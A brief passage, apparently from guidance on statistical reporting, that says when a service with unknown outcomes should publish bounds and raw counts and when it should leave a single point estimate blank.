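A service with only 3% of its outcomes unknown can publish its bounds without contacting anyone. A service with 500 of 1,000 outcomes unknown and no follow-up should publish the four counts and the bounds, and leave the single estimate blank.
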